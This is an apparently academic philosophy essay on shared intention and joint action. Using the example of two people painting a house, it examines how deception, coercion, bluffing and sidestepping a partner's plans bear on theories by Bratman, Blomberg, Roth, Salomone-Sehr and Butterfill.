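Schönherr also goes further than Blomberg by describing partners who would not have acted together if the facts had been common knowledge between them. Sarah goes jogging with Bob only because she thinks he would keep going in the rain. In fact he would give up, but the sun shines and they finish the run. Christopher Kutz suggests that joint action requires partners who would not change their plans if they learned everything about each other's, and Sarah fails this test. Schönherr replies that people are often mistaken about how determined their companions are, so the test would exclude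 a good deal of ordinary joint action. That seems right about Sarah and Bob, but his other main example is less convincing. Two people travel side by side from Baltimore to Philadelphia, one on the way to New York and the other on the way to Ocean City. Each wrongly thinks they have the same destination, and each would have flown to his own alone had he known the truth. It is not obvious whether they go to Philadelphia together or merely keep each other company on two separate trips.

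Someone might defend the condition by arguing that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, so people who intentionally act together must know that they are acting together. Blomberg (2018), in *Practical knowledge and acting together*, opposes extending this view of intentional action to joint action. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) accepts some of the arguments that ordinary people lack common knowledge, but keeps the notion by assigning it to ideally rational people, who differ from us in kind. If they differ in this way, theories about them do not predict what Ana and Ben will do.

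In the tower case, Hector has made a mistake, but nobody has deceived anybody. The common-knowledge condition, however, concerns only what the partners know, not how they came to be ignorant. If the tower is a joint achievement despite an innocent gap in their knowledge, then a similar gap that one partner created by lying does not by itself rule out joint action. An argument that it does must rest on something else, such as the liar's reasons for creating the gap.

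### Believing it when it is time to act

Friedenberg and Halpern defend a belief condition weaker than common belief. In what they call joint behaviour, people do their parts because they believe that everyone else will. Two crooks, Jasper and Horace, do not act jointly in this sense, because neither is aware of the other. They independently decide to rob the same bank on the same day, and each knows how to bypass only half of its security systems. Between them they disable all the systems and get away with the money.

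Friedenberg and Halpern argue that joint behaviour does not require common belief, contrary to what earlier theorists had concluded. In their example, General Y cannot defeat an enemy alone and has to move on. She lays traps to block its retreat, as she was trained to do, and leaves a soldier behind to inform General Z, who will arrive at noon the next day. At 11:30 she receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z. He arrives on time, attacks, and drives the enemy into her traps. Z did not know before noon that the enemy was there, and from 11:30 Y thought he would never come, so they never had a common belief about what they were doing. Friedenberg and Halpern still think it clear that the generals defeated the enemy jointly.

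The generals did have action-stamped common belief. Each believed, when acting, that both would do their parts, that the other would believe this when acting, and so on. The paper proves that a group has action-stamped common belief that its members will all do their parts if, in every course of events in the model, anyone who acts for the group believes at that moment that they will. When Y acts, she believes that both will do their parts. The condition covers every situation she considers possible, so in each of them Z has the same belief if he acts. Since she believes he will act, she also believes he will have that belief when he does. Repeating this step yields all the higher levels. The converse also holds.

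Friedenberg and Halpern apply this to a rescue after an earthquake. A team shores up a collapsed building so that a robot can lift off the roof. The team expects the robot within two or three hours, but it takes eight. By then the robot has to allow for the possibility that the team has given up on it. If its designers required common belief for teamwork, the robot will not proceed, and everyone will wait a week for heavier machinery. If they required only action-stamped common belief, it can start at once, because the team believed in the plan while shoring up the building.

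They find Blomberg's argument convincing and see no conflict with their theorem, because it requires Hector to have a belief about what Celia will do, not about what she intends, and he has that belief. They are less receptive to Ludwig's view that people can act together with little confidence in one another, and say he has a much broader kind of cooperation in mind. The same reply would apply to Jankovic's case of a spy who suspects that some of her team are double agents but does her part in the hope that the others will do theirs. If they all do, Jankovic thinks it reasonable to say that they carried out the mission together intentionally. If she is right, wary partners can also act together, and the theorem describes only the confident ones.

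The theorem has two consequences for deception. First, a lie told after a partner has finished her part comes too late to matter, as the false report to General Y did. If Ana scrapes the wall on Friday expecting Ben to paint it on Saturday, and he pretends to be ill on Friday night, she still held the belief when she acted. Second, the condition applies only to people who act. If Ben takes the money for the paint and never turns up, he does not violate it, and Ana's trusting belief may be enough to satisfy it even though she is painting alone. Friedenberg and Halpern say that belief may not be the only thing joint behaviour requires, and this case shows that it isn't.

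### Settling what a partner will do

Ana's beliefs about Ben also affect whether she can form her intention, since he decides whether he paints. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, traces this problem of control to the general condition that I can intend only what I take to be up to me to settle. Ana therefore cannot intend that they paint together unless she can settle whether they do, but if she settles it for both of them, they hardly seem to be sharing the activity. The philosopher David Velleman would make each partner's intention conditional on the other's, while Bratman appeals to prediction.

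People often make plans that depend on things outside their control. Someone can intend to get a tan at the beach this afternoon if she can reasonably predict sunshine. In the same way, Ana can intend that she and Ben paint if she can predict that he will intend it too. Ben is still free to decide for himself.

Roth doubts that this is the right attitude to a partner. In his example, I know that you care about a political cause but would never get round to attending a protest. I suggest lunch and a film in town because I have worked out that the gap between them will be too short for work but just long enough for a nearby protest. We come across the protest, as I planned, and you join in, as I predicted. I intended us to join it, but Roth denies that my intention was a commitment to a shared activity, because I was using you. He grants that not everyone shares this reaction, so he does not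 base his argument on it.

His main objection is that the strategy would require Ana to predict her own intention. She can rely on Ben's intention only if it is likely to be effective, and it will be effective only if she intends to paint too. So to be confident in Ben's intention, she must already have predicted her own. But then she has nothing left to decide, and weighing the reasons for painting is pointless.

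Bratman's own version avoids this, because Ana predicts only that Ben will intend it if she does, which leaves her free to decide. Roth admits that he has not refuted this version. His remaining worry is that Ana can see herself as settling the matter but can never see Ben in quite the same way, since that would again involve predicting her own intention. He may be right, but this worry is about how the partners regard each other, and it does not prevent either of them from forming the intention.

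Much of Bratman's reply still holds if Ben may be lying, because Ana can predict what he will do without relying on his honesty. He may be a habitual liar who has turned up on each of the last six Saturdays. Prediction is harder when Ana's only evidence is his word, since a sham partner would also tell her "If you're in, I'm in". If she believes it, she can rationally form her intention and think she has settled what they will both do, when she has settled only what she will do. Ben, however, knows both their plans and can predict her very well. If he wants the house painted and steers her into it, as Roth's friend steers you to the protest, he has all the predictive knowledge that Bratman's reply requires. Prediction can therefore explain how someone is able to intend a joint activity, but not how a partner differs from a manipulator.

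### Relying on a partner without believing

Ana will often neither believe nor disbelieve Ben. Facundo Alonso argued in 2009 that partners need to rely on each other, and that they can do so without believing that the other will do his part. To rely on something is to treat it as settled for the purposes of planning, and people can have practical reasons as well as evidence for doing so. Ana might plan her Saturday around Ben's help because she has no better option, while privately thinking there is about an even chance that he will come. Alonso also uses reliance to explain why partners normally acquire obligations to each other.

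Roth considers a similar suggestion, that partners trust each other instead of predicting each other's actions, and asks what "trust" means here. If trust is only permission to predict without evidence, we still need to explain where that permission comes from. Reliance is easier to defend because what is at stake can make it reasonable.

Suppose that finishing the house together is worth 10 to Ana. If she starts the joint job and Ben abandons her, she loses 5. If she works alone from the beginning on something smaller, she gets 2. Let p be the probability that Ben stays. Joining him has an expected value of 10p − 5(1 − p), and it beats working alone when

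10p − 5(1 − p) > 2, so 15p > 7, so p > 7/15, or about 0.47.

At p = 0.5 joining is worth 2.5 to her, so she should join even though she does not believe that he will stay. If the true probability is 0.4, joining is worth only 1 and she would do better alone. But if Ben lies and convinces her that it is 0.6, she will expect 4 and join.

Joining can be rational at this level even if Ana and Ben do not share an intention. The calculation would be the same if Ben were a hired paint sprayer that breaks down half the time, and nobody shares an intention with a paint sprayer. The figure of 0.5 fits a hesitant friend, a man who comes only when someone threatens him, and a swindler who sometimes finds it convenient to finish the job. It also does not show whether Ana intends to act by way of Ben's intention, to fit her subplans to his, or to help him if he gets stuck. Reliance could at most replace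 the belief in Bratman's account, and Ana and Ben would still need the intentions.

### Creatures that cooperate and deceive

Calculating like this takes some sophistication. In *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, Butterfill and Pacherie (2020) ask how much coordination is possible with far less of it. They imagine designing a series of creatures, each with its ancestors' abilities and something new. They do not claim that any real species developed this way.

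Alphonso and his kin can recognise the goals of other creatures' actions but have no notion of knowledge or belief. When two of them push at a boulder that blocks their path, they fall into a rhythm and rock it out of the way. Harvesting jackfruit takes several of them. If there are two equally good trees, Alphonso starts on one as if the others were going to join him, which makes that tree more attractive to them, and he gives up if nobody comes. This works because he loses little if he ends up alone. Hunting a large pig alone is dangerous, so a hunter is in much the same position as Ana would be if she stood to lose 50 instead of 5 by being abandoned. She would then join only if the probability that she would not be abandoned were at least about 0.87.

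More sophisticated hunters could rely on common knowledge that they had all noticed the pig. Alphonso's kin use two heuristics instead. Under the salience heuristic, they count on the others to join in when the target makes a noise or has a smell that nobody nearby could miss, and nothing else stands out as much. Under the triangulation heuristic, Alphonso attacks if he can see that a companion has a line of sight to both him and the pig, or is reacting to them. Both heuristics can fail, but they pick out situations in which people would often have common knowledge.

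His descendants form two groups. Beki's kin begin to point and cry out, at first from frustration. When two pigs appear and neither stands out, a cry directed at one of them shows the group which to attack, and Beki's kin learn to call deliberately. Bemi's kin live where food is scarce, and the stronger ones steal from the weaker. A weak individual that freezes from anxiety beside some berries, instead of eating them, tends to keep them. So the weak learn to hold back on purpose, then to walk past as if there were no berries. Eventually they learn to hide food even from rivals who are not hungry yet. This is tactical deception, but it doesn't require any of them to think about what a rival believes.

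The Kimi descend from both groups and inherit both sets of skills. When they call one another to a hunt, Bemi's kin hear them and steal the catch. But Bemi's kin also run away when they hear the Kimi's danger calls, so some Kimi start giving false ones. At first these frighten the other Kimi too. But the Kimi live close enough together to notice when a danger call leads to a meal, and they learn to tell false calls from real ones, while their rivals do not. Eventually a Kimi can give a false alarm while silently signalling to its companions that there is food. Butterfill and Pacherie call this selective deception.

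Butterfill and Pacherie leave open whether any of these creatures strictly speaking act jointly, though what they do looks very much like it. The story makes it plausible that partners could coordinate, and deceive outsiders together, without common knowledge. It gives weaker support for coordination between partners who deceive each other, because the Kimi hunt well only once the false alarms have stopped fooling their own side. The substitutes for common knowledge also differ in how easy they are to fake. A pig makes its noise whatever Alphonso wants, whereas a caller controls the call. Similarly, Ben's van outside the house with the ladder on its roof is better evidence than a text message saying he is on his way. Butterfill and Pacherie suggest that as false calls spread, the creatures may need to tell sincere calls from deceptive ones and track how often others deceive, and that a crude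 understanding of other minds might develop to meet that need.

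## Which deceptions a shared intention can survive

The Kimi do well by deceiving outsiders together, and so can Ana and Ben. If they paint over a patch of damp to cheat a buyer, lying to the buyer doesn't stop them sharing the intention to paint. Adam Morton, in his 2014 review of Bratman's *Shared Agency*, suspects that partners in a fraud still hold each other to certain standards, an honour among thieves, though these fall short of moral obligations all things considered. It is harder to say whether a shared intention survives when Ben deceives Ana. The answer depends on what he deceives her about and what he uses the deception to do.

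### Shared but not cooperative

In the first chapter of his 2014 book, Bratman distinguishes shared intentional activity from shared cooperative activity. People engage in shared intentional activity when a shared intention guides what they do in the right way. Shared cooperative activity is a special case that also excludes coercion and deception between the participants. Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, reports that Bratman regards the cooperative notion as moralised. Bratman thinks that when one partner has coerced the other, what they do is "ill-described as a cooperative activity" but may still be a shared intentional activity. He admits that drawing the line here takes "a bit of linguistic legislation". His later example is the bridge over the River Kwai. The Japanese troops and their British prisoners might share an intention to build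 it, although the troops have forced the prisoners to take part.

Butterfill's lecture *Joint Action* uses a walk at gunpoint to explain how this is possible. The gun sustains the frightened walker's intention. A lie can also sustain an intention. Suppose Ben falsely tells Ana that the council will fine her unless she repaints the house by Monday. She now intends that they paint the house, and Ben can plan around her intention just as an honest partner would.

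Bratman appears to accept this in his 2022 lecture, where he asks whether people who share an intention always have obligations to each other. One of his hard cases is a partner whose participation in the shared intention arises from "significant deception". The case would not be hard if the deception had prevented the partners from sharing an intention.

According to Morton, Bratman also holds that too much deception or coercion will block shared activity. If this claim applies to shared intentional activity in general, it is hard to reconcile with the bridge. It makes more sense as a claim about cooperative activity, or about deception so extensive that Ana has no relevant intention left for Ben to rely on. Morton objects that people have always relied on achieving things jointly, even though they have usually lived with great inequalities of power and have rarely been completely frank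 with one another.

This would refute a theory that any lie between partners destroys a shared intention. Bratman can reply that much of what people have achieved jointly was intentional and shared without being cooperative. He can also point out that his conditions are only meant to be sufficient, so less frank partners may share intentions in some other way. But if frank partners are rare, a model of them explains little of what people have built together.

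How rare shared intentions are depends on what the participants have to be frank about. In the 2022 lecture, Bratman requires the elements of a shared intention to be out in the open only "to a large extent", meaning that each participant could come to know about them from evidence. These elements are the participants' intentions and how those intentions depend on each other, so they do not include Ben's debts, his past or his opinion of Ana. People who are rarely completely frank may still be frank enough about the job they are doing to share an intention.

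### What Ben lies about

Ben might lie about his reasons. Ana wants the house painted so that she can sell it. Ben wants to go on living there and hopes she will like the painted house too much to sell it, but he tells her that he is looking forward to moving out. He still intends that they paint the house, partly by way of her intention, and he is willing to fit his subplans to hers. She is wrong about why he is painting, but none of Bratman's conditions concerns the participants' reasons. It would be different if Ben secretly chose a shade of purple that would put buyers off, because he would then be hiding a subplan as well as a reason.

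The invented fine is a lie about the world, and it also leaves the conditions intact. But Ben can also use this kind of lie to get the color he wants. Suppose Ana wants red and he wants blue, and he tells her that the shop has run out of red. She gives way, and they both plan to use blue. Their subplans mesh, and Ben intended them to, so he may satisfy the condition on mesh. But he isn't responsive to Ana in planning, because she has adjusted her plan to what she takes to be the facts, while he hasn't adjusted his to her wish for red. The lie about the fine gave her a false reason to join in, whereas this lie takes away her say in a decision they were supposed to make together.

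Ben's lies about his own subplan also differ in their effects. Suppose he tells Ana that he will scrape the window frames by hand, but he means to use a heat gun, which she considers cheating. The frames will still be ready when she needs them, and Bratman does not require partners to know the details of each other's plans, so this lie breaks none of his conditions. But if Ben secretly buys blue paint after Ana has refused it, and plans to cover the front of the house before she gets back, he does not intend their subplans to mesh. In *Cooperation*, Salomone-Sehr says that a similar purchase may undermine the shared intention, especially if the buyer's partner knew that other colours were available at a similar price. The price matters because it is evidence of what Ben intends. If blue were the only paint they could afford, he might just be trying to get the house painted.

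Even then, they may still share an intention to paint the house. Blomberg agrees with Ludwig that people can arguably act together intentionally while one of them engages in modest sabotage, as the jealous brother does. He also describes an example he credits to Gilbert, in which two people are cooking when the oven door breaks open at a crucial moment. One shoves the other against the door to keep the heat in. The other protests, but may be glad of it later because it saved the dinner. One partner can thus briefly override the other's plans by force without ending the joint action, and a lie could do the same. If Ben notices a wasps' nest above Ana's ladder and knows that she panics around wasps, he might tell her that he needs her on the other side of the house. He would be deceiving her to keep the painting going, and she would probably thank him.

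Ben might also exaggerate his readiness to finish. He says he will see the job through, but he would leave at once if someone offered him paid work, and he expects an offer. As long as nobody makes one, he does intend that they paint the house. The problem is the interdependence of their intentions, which lets Ana think she can settle whether they both paint. In the 2022 lecture, Bratman requires the intentions to depend on each other only "other things equal", and he adds that partners can be right to think they have this control. Ana is wrong to think she has it. One could argue that a job offer means other things are not equal, but this is less convincing when Ben expects the offer and Ana has no idea of it. If no offer comes and they finish, they are in the same position as Sarah and Bob, who completed their run because it didn't rain, except that Ben created the false impression on purpose.

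If Ben has already decided to stop on Sunday night, whatever state the walls are in, he does not intend that they paint the house, and he has deceived Ana about the goal. In a more extreme case, he only wants a ladder against the wall so that he can climb through a neighbour's window and then leave. Here the first of Bratman's conditions fails. That alone does not prove that they share no intention to paint, since the conditions are only sufficient. A further reason to think they share none is that Ben has no plan to get the house painted, so he has nothing to coordinate with Ana's plan and no reason to bargain with her about how to paint. If he wants both the burglary and a painted house, they can share the intention to paint the house, but she has no part in the burglary.

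| What Ben deceives Ana about | Case | Condition it breaks | Do they share an intention to paint the house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| His reasons for taking part | He says he looks forward to moving out, but he hopes to stay. | None | Yes |
| The world, to make her join | He invents a fine. | None | Yes, but they are not engaged in shared cooperative activity |
| The world, to settle a detail | He says the shop has no red paint. | Responsiveness in planning | Probably, though he has decided the colour for her |
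| His own subplan, where it fits hers | He hides the heat gun. | None | Yes |
| His own subplan, where it conflicts with hers | He secretly buys the blue paint she refused. | Intended mesh | Probably, if they still coordinate on the rest of the job |
| His readiness to finish | He would leave for paid work. | Interdependence, and therefore common knowledge of it | Probably, for as long as he intends to paint |
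| The goal | He only wants the ladder for a burglary. | Intending that they paint | No |

In the table, Ben tells one lie at a time, but in practice one lie often requires another. For example, someone who has invented a fine may then have to hide what he plans to do about it. The answers marked "probably" depend on a judgment about how much coordination is enough, because Bratman's conditions do not specify this.

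### Hidden motives

The first row of the table is the most controversial, because some philosophers think that partners must share reasons as well as intentions. Bratman disagrees, saying that two people can share an intention to travel to Boston for different reasons. He considers it a strength of his theory that it allows for people acting together despite large differences in what they care about. Christine Korsgaard holds that people who interact must reason together, and that each must treat the other's reasons as having force for both of them. Raimo Tuomela's later theory requires all participants to share a group reason.

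In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Roth shows how someone might arrive at such a requirement from Bratman's own starting point. If Ana's and Ben's subplans have to fit together, it may seem that the larger purposes behind their plans should too. There is also a practical argument. Ana wants to sell the house, so she prefers a neutral colour that buyers will like, while Ben wants to stay and prefers dark green. They have no common standard for choosing between the two colours. If a buyer offers to take the house unpainted, only Ben will still have a reason to continue.

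Roth's legislators from rival parties count against this, since they have opposed reasons for passing the law, yet it would be strange to deny that they pass it together. The practical argument is also weaker than it seems. People with different purposes have more to bargain about, but Bratman thinks a shared intention is partly meant to give them a framework for bargaining. Ana and Ben might settle on grey. Their agreement may be less stable than one between people with a common purpose, but a fragile intention can still be shared.

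Korsgaard's requirement is harder to dismiss when one partner hides his reasons. Ana can give weight to Ben's wish to stay in the house without sharing it, so partners with opposed reasons might meet the requirement. But she cannot give weight to a wish she knows nothing about. On this view, Ben's lie about moving out prevents them from reasoning together even if it does not affect the painting. Yet many legislators also hide their real reasons and still pass laws together. Korsgaard may have identified something valuable that Ana and Ben lack, but they do not seem to need it to share an intention.

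Roth suggests only that a wish to control the other participant might compromise the sharing. A defender of Bratman could reply that Ben may have such a motive and still meet all of Bratman's conditions. He might paint with Ana so that she will feel indebted to him, intending to take advantage of this next year. Until then, he keeps to the plan and is ready to hold the ladder whenever she needs it.

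But suppose Ben wants to use the weekend to get Ana used to obeying him. He will have a reason to overrule her about the colour even if he likes the one she has chosen. He can no longer intend that they settle such matters by adjusting to each other, because adjusting to her would defeat his purpose. Roth's suggestion is more plausible here than in the debt case. A manipulative motive compromises the shared intention when it affects how Ben is disposed to treat Ana's plans during the work. If it concerns only what he will do afterwards, it gives her good grounds for complaint but does not show that they were not painting together.

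### Bluffing and cheating

Blomberg, like Bratman, Gilbert and Ludwig, counts competitive games such as chess and boxing as joint intentional actions, even though each player openly tries to defeat the other. If Ana and Ben play chess, each intends that they play and relies on the other's intention to play. But their plans to checkmate each other cannot both succeed, so they could not satisfy the mesh condition if it required their subplans to mesh all the way down to the moves they make.

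The solution is to require plans to mesh only down to a certain level. Ana and Ben intend their plans to mesh on who plays white, which moves are legal and when the game is over. Below that level they have plans for winning, and neither intends these to mesh with the other's. Each may even want the other's plan to conflict with their own, since playing against someone who isn't trying is dull. Blomberg still distinguishes such games from fully cooperative action, in which the participants coordinate their intentions all the way down to what they do.

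Poker adds deception to the competition. Suppose there is £10 in the pot. Ben has a worthless hand, but he bets £10 so that Ana will think it is strong. He is trying to make her believe something false, so he is deceiving her. But the mesh they intend does not extend to how each of them bets, and they both know that either may bluff. Ana can take this into account. If she calls, she risks £10 to win the £20 now in the pot. Suppose that she wins if he is bluffing and loses if he is not, and let q be the probability that he is bluffing. Calling is worth more to her than folding when

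20q − 10(1 − q) > 0, so q > 1/3.

If a poker player has seen her opponent bluff about half the time in this position, she should call. His bluff may succeed, but only if she chooses to fold, a decision the game leaves to her, based on the kind of evidence the game provides.

Now suppose Ben has marked the cards. He can cheat this way without saying anything false or betting on a weak hand. But Ana plans to play a game in which neither can see the other's cards, and he plans to play one in which he can see hers. Their plans therefore conflict at the level where they were supposed to mesh. Her calculation is no longer reliable either, because she estimates q from how someone would bet without knowing her hand. So cheats differ from bluffers by breaking the terms on which the players agreed to deceive each other, not necessarily by deceiving more.

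Kutz suggests that partners in a joint action would not change their plans if they knew everything about each other's. Ana would certainly change hers if she knew that Ben was bluffing in a hand of poker, so poker players seem to fail this test. But she would not stop playing if she learned that he often bluffs, though she probably would if she learned that he often marks the cards. The test works better if it is applied to the general ways in which partners mean to treat each other, and not to every move.

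Ana and Ben's bargaining over paint can resemble poker. Ben may say that he cannot live with red walls when he only slightly prefers blue, or threaten to quit unless Ana takes the difficult north wall when he would carry on anyway. If they both treat bargaining as a contest in which people exaggerate, these are bluffs, and the two can intend their plans for the painting to mesh without intending their bargaining tactics to mesh too. But Ben cannot decide by himself how far the mesh must extend. Otherwise, someone who marked the cards in poker could excuse it by saying that he was playing a game that allowed it. If Ana thinks they are telling each other honestly what they can live with, Ben's exaggeration is closer to cheating.

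### Cooperating without a shared intention

If coerced and deceived people can share an intention, something other than shared intention must distinguish cooperation. Salomone-Sehr argues that a shared intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. His first example is a large firm whose workers do what their roles require. They may not care about the firm's profits or know how their work contributes to the product, so they need not share an intention about either. The firm may not have an intention of its own either. If one director makes every decision, the intentions behind the firm's plans are his alone. Salomone-Sehr thinks the workers can still cooperate.

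He also gives an example without an institution. Claude is on a climbing wall when his friend Dominique, who wants to practise teaching, starts calling out which holds to grab. He would rather be left alone, but he doesn't want to upset her, so he follows her instructions and waits for her to lose interest. She has a plan in which she teaches and he learns, but he doesn't intend to carry it out. They don't even intend the same moves. At one point she directs him to holds she thinks he can't reach, to draw his attention to nearby ones he can use next time. He makes a special effort and reaches the holds she named.

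Someone might object that they share a vague intention to have fun, or to do something together. Salomone-Sehr replies that an intention that vague does not guide what either of them does, and that once it is specific enough to guide them, they no longer have the same one, because her fun lies in teaching and his, if he has any, lies in not offending her. This reply is good, but one might still doubt that Claude is cooperating rather than humouring her. The example is more persuasive if cooperation comes in degrees.

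Claude and Dominique also conceal a good deal from each other in this example. He hides his reluctance, and she sends him to holds she believes are out of reach without telling him why. If they are cooperating, then people can cooperate without being frank about their motives or plans, and in this respect the example supports Morton's observation about how people get things done.

To show that a shared intention is not sufficient for cooperation, Salomone-Sehr has to address a view he finds in Searle, that an activity can be cooperative under one description and not under another. A game of chess is not cooperative under the description "the activity that ended in your humiliating defeat". But the players share an intention to follow the rules, and on Searle's view they cooperate under the description "following the rules". A defender of this view could say the same of the River Kwai case,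 where the troops and prisoners share an intention to build a bridge, and nothing in the words "build a bridge" suggests coercion.

Salomone-Sehr therefore looks for a shared intention whose content is uncooperative. Azealia and Bryn are football teammates who can score either by contributing equally and sharing the applause or by letting one outshine the other. Each would most like to be the star, but if both try, they will not score, which both like least. Azealia holds back, and Bryn takes advantage. Azealia knows how competitive she is, so she makes being outshone an explicit part of her plan in case she forgets and ruins the move. They now share an intention to score by way of Bryn outshining Azealia. Salomone-Sehr thinks they do not cooperate under this description, because Bryn is exploiting Azealia.

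The example works only if we see Bryn's conduct as exploitation. It could also be ordinary bargaining in which one side gives way, as when Ana accepts blue walls to get the job started. Salomone-Sehr's variation, in which Bryn threatens Azealia before the match to make her accept the lesser role, is more convincing, because it seems wrong to call their play cooperative under any description.

He himself proposes two conditions, which he argues are together necessary and sufficient for cooperation. The coordination condition requires the participants' activities to interlock and serve a common purpose, whether or not the participants intend that purpose. Two people who separately pick up bottles on the same beach have the same purpose, but their activities do not interlock. Two boxers in a clinch constantly adjust to each other, but each is trying to frustrate the other, so they have no common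 purpose. The agency condition requires that no participant undermine another's agency, or try to, as part of carrying out the activity. The main ways to do this, he says, are coercion and exploitation, and people may exploit one another through deception.

Some people would also require a willingness to help. Salomone-Sehr replies with a singing contest in which rivals must sing a duet and the judges mark each singer separately on how well the two keep together. The singers have no reason to go out of their way to help each other, but they still cooperate in singing the duet. He also accepts that commuters who steer around one another in a crowded station cooperate if they satisfy the agency condition. The two dishwashers in the cramped kitchen would probably qualify too, although philosophers introduced such cases as examples of people who are not acting together. He considers this breadth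 an advantage because he thinks theories of shared intention have neglected looser forms of joint activity.

The agency condition is the main part of the proposal that distinguishes Ben's lies to Ana. It explains why the invented fine is worse than a lie about his age. He uses the fine to get her labour, whereas his age has nothing to do with how they paint. The lie about the red paint also violates the condition, because it takes a choice away from her. It is less clear whether the lie that he looks forward to moving out does. If Ana would have refused to paint with him had she known the truth, he has arguably used her, but if she would only have laughed, it is hard to see how he has undermined her agency. The proposal therefore needs to explain when a false belief undermines someone's agency, since knowing that Ben lied and that Ana would have liked to know the truth is not enough to decide.

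### The divorced economists

Butterfill sets out an argument against Bratman based on the gap between sharing an intention and cooperating. Searle says that the notion of a we-intention implies the notion of cooperation, while Bratman accepts that people can meet his conditions for shared intention without cooperating. If both are right, those conditions are not sufficient for shared intention, and Bratman claims only that they are sufficient.

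Butterfill objects that, to accept the argument, we would need a way to know that Searle is right and what cooperation is. Bratman's linguistic legislation settles neither question. Butterfill also complains that philosophers tend to define cooperation as acting on a shared intention without deceiving or coercing anyone, and then use shared intentions to explain how people can cooperate. He would prefer to describe cooperation first and then look for the mechanism.

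His own description starts with two married economists. When they sell a house or bring up their children, each considers only the total effort required of the two of them. Then they divorce. They still do things together when it benefits them both, but now each considers only his or her own effort, and would demand as much as possible of the other to save a trivial amount of it. Suppose they have two ways of preparing a house for sale. One takes each of them three hours. The other takes her two hours and him nine. If the choice is hers, she will choose the first while they are married, because it takes six hours in total instead of eleven, and the second after the divorce, because it saves her an hour.

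Butterfill thinks the couple are clearly more cooperative while married, although they engage in mutually beneficial activities both before and after. He proposes that people's actions are cooperative to the extent that each person, in choosing how to act, aims for the best overall balance between how well everyone's actions serve their goals and how demanding those actions are. He admits that he has no argument against someone who denies that the contrast in the couple's case has anything to do with cooperation.

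The divorced economists could probably meet Bratman's conditions. Each may intend that they sell the house by way of the other's intention and meshing subplans, and each may help when the sale depends on it. Their subplans can mesh even if one subplan requires nine hours of work from someone who could have worked only three. So people can share an intention while being quite uncooperative in Butterfill's sense.

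This does not rescue the argument against Bratman. Blomberg points out that even what Bratman calls shared intentional activity is cooperative in one sense, since participants are normally disposed to help each other and treat each other as partners rather than tools. If Searle means this kind of cooperation, people who meet Bratman's conditions normally have it. If he means the moralised kind, they may lack it, but the bridge builders make it implausible that every shared intention requires it. It is also implausible that every shared intention requires a concern with total costs, since the divorced economists lack this concern while they sell their house together. The argument needs a single sense of "cooperation" that makes both Searle's claim and Bratman's concession true, and nobody has supplied one.

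A concern for total costs does not require honesty either. The divorced economists may tell each other exactly what they are doing and why. But Ben, who doesn't mind heights much, might tell Ana that he loves them, because he knows that she is terrified of the ladder and would otherwise insist on taking her turn. He would be lying about his preferences to keep down the total cost of the job to both of them.

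## Openness to sidestepping a partner's plans

Sidestepping a partner means bringing about the joint result in a way that bypasses the partner's plans or choices. Someone is open to sidestepping if she has not ruled it out, whether or not she ever does it, so a partner who has never lied or broken an agreement may still be open to it.

Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed that she will choose the colour for the back of the house and he will choose the colour for the front. He is going to buy his paint on Friday and leave it in the shed overnight. He is considering mustard yellow, which she dislikes. She has a key to the shed and could swap his tins for grey ones during the night. Ben would think the shop had mixed the wrong colour, and he would probably use it to save the weekend. There are four cases to distinguish:

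- Ana swaps the tins.
- She has secretly decided that the front will be grey, and will replace whatever he buys.
- She secretly plans to swap the tins if he buys yellow, and to leave them alone if he doesn't.
- She has no plan to swap them, but she has not ruled it out.

Ana could swap the tins without having planned to. She might wake at two, think of the yellow and go down to the shed on an impulse, having been a sincere partner until then. She could also decide to swap them, then oversleep and never do it. Sharing an intention depends on the partners' attitudes, so her decision matters more than the swap. Once she has decided, she is in much the same position as Ben when he secretly bought the blue paint, and she and Ben may still share an intention to paint the house. The case is less clear if she has only a conditional plan, or no plan at all.

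Most honest people have never considered swapping a partner's paint, but that doesn't make them open to it. An intention can rule out options the person hasn't thought of. Bratman gives the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month, which rules out buying a ticket to Paris instead, even if he has never thought of Paris, because he would dismiss the idea if it came up. Similarly, Ana has ruled out swapping the tins if she would dismiss the idea because of what she and Ben are doing together. She is open to it if she would weigh it like any other way of getting a grey house.

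### The argument from openness

One can argue that openness alone defeats a shared intention:

1. Sharing an intention requires each partner to intend the result by way of the other's plans.
2. Whoever intends this rules out routes that go around the other.
3. Someone who is open to sidestepping has not ruled them out.
4. So she does not share the intention.

Bratman came close to this in 1993 when, as Blomberg reports, he described a kind of coercion in which one person either intends to "bypass the other's intentions/subplans" or does not care whether she does. Indifference thus counts the same as a decision to bypass them. Blomberg calls this brute coercion, and his example is a cook who handcuffs his partner to a broken oven door to keep it shut. Swapping tins involves no force, but it bypasses Ben's plan just as effectively. Blomberg would accept the argument only for a shared *cooperative*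 intention, because he allows that joint action may survive a brief use of force.

Premise 1 goes beyond Bratman, who claims only that his conditions are sufficient for a shared intention. Ludwig gives a reason to accept it anyway. He finds it implausible that shared intention consists of different things in different cases. If he is right, all the cases have a common core, and intending to act by way of the other's plans is a good candidate for it, since Ludwig regards intended mesh as one of Bratman's central insights. But Ludwig also thinks that the jealous brother, who spoils a little of his sister's work, shares an intention with her, so the core can hardly include a commitment to all of a partner's plans. Premise 1 is defensible only in a weaker form, which requires each partner to intend to act by way of the other's plans for enough of the job.

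Being ready to revise an intention differs from accepting an option that conflicts with it now. This distinction answers the objection to premise 2 that people can revise any intention. Ana intends to paint on Saturday even though she would drop the plan if her mother fell ill, and the objection treats her readiness to depart from Ben's plan the same way. But if her mother falls ill, Ana has to give up the plan to paint before she can make another one. If she is open to swapping the tins, she would do it while still counting on Ben's labour and on his belief that the front is his to choose. Bratman also thinks planners are under rational pressure not to reconsider a plan without new information. Her mother's illness would be new information, but Ben's buying yellow would not, because Ana knew he might when she agreed to let him choose.

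Backup plans are a more serious difficulty. Someone who intends to reach the airport by train may also have the number of a taxi firm, and she still intends to go by train. Similarly, Ana might intend to paint the house by way of Ben's plans and keep another route in reserve. Whether this is compatible with premise 2 depends on when she would use the reserve. If Ben breaks his wrist and Ana finishes the front herself, she has not gone around his plans, because he no longer has any. This is like taking the taxi when the train fails. But if Ben buys yellow paint, his plan has not failed, even though Ana dislikes the result. If she keeps a reserve for that case, she intends to follow his plans only when she agrees with them.

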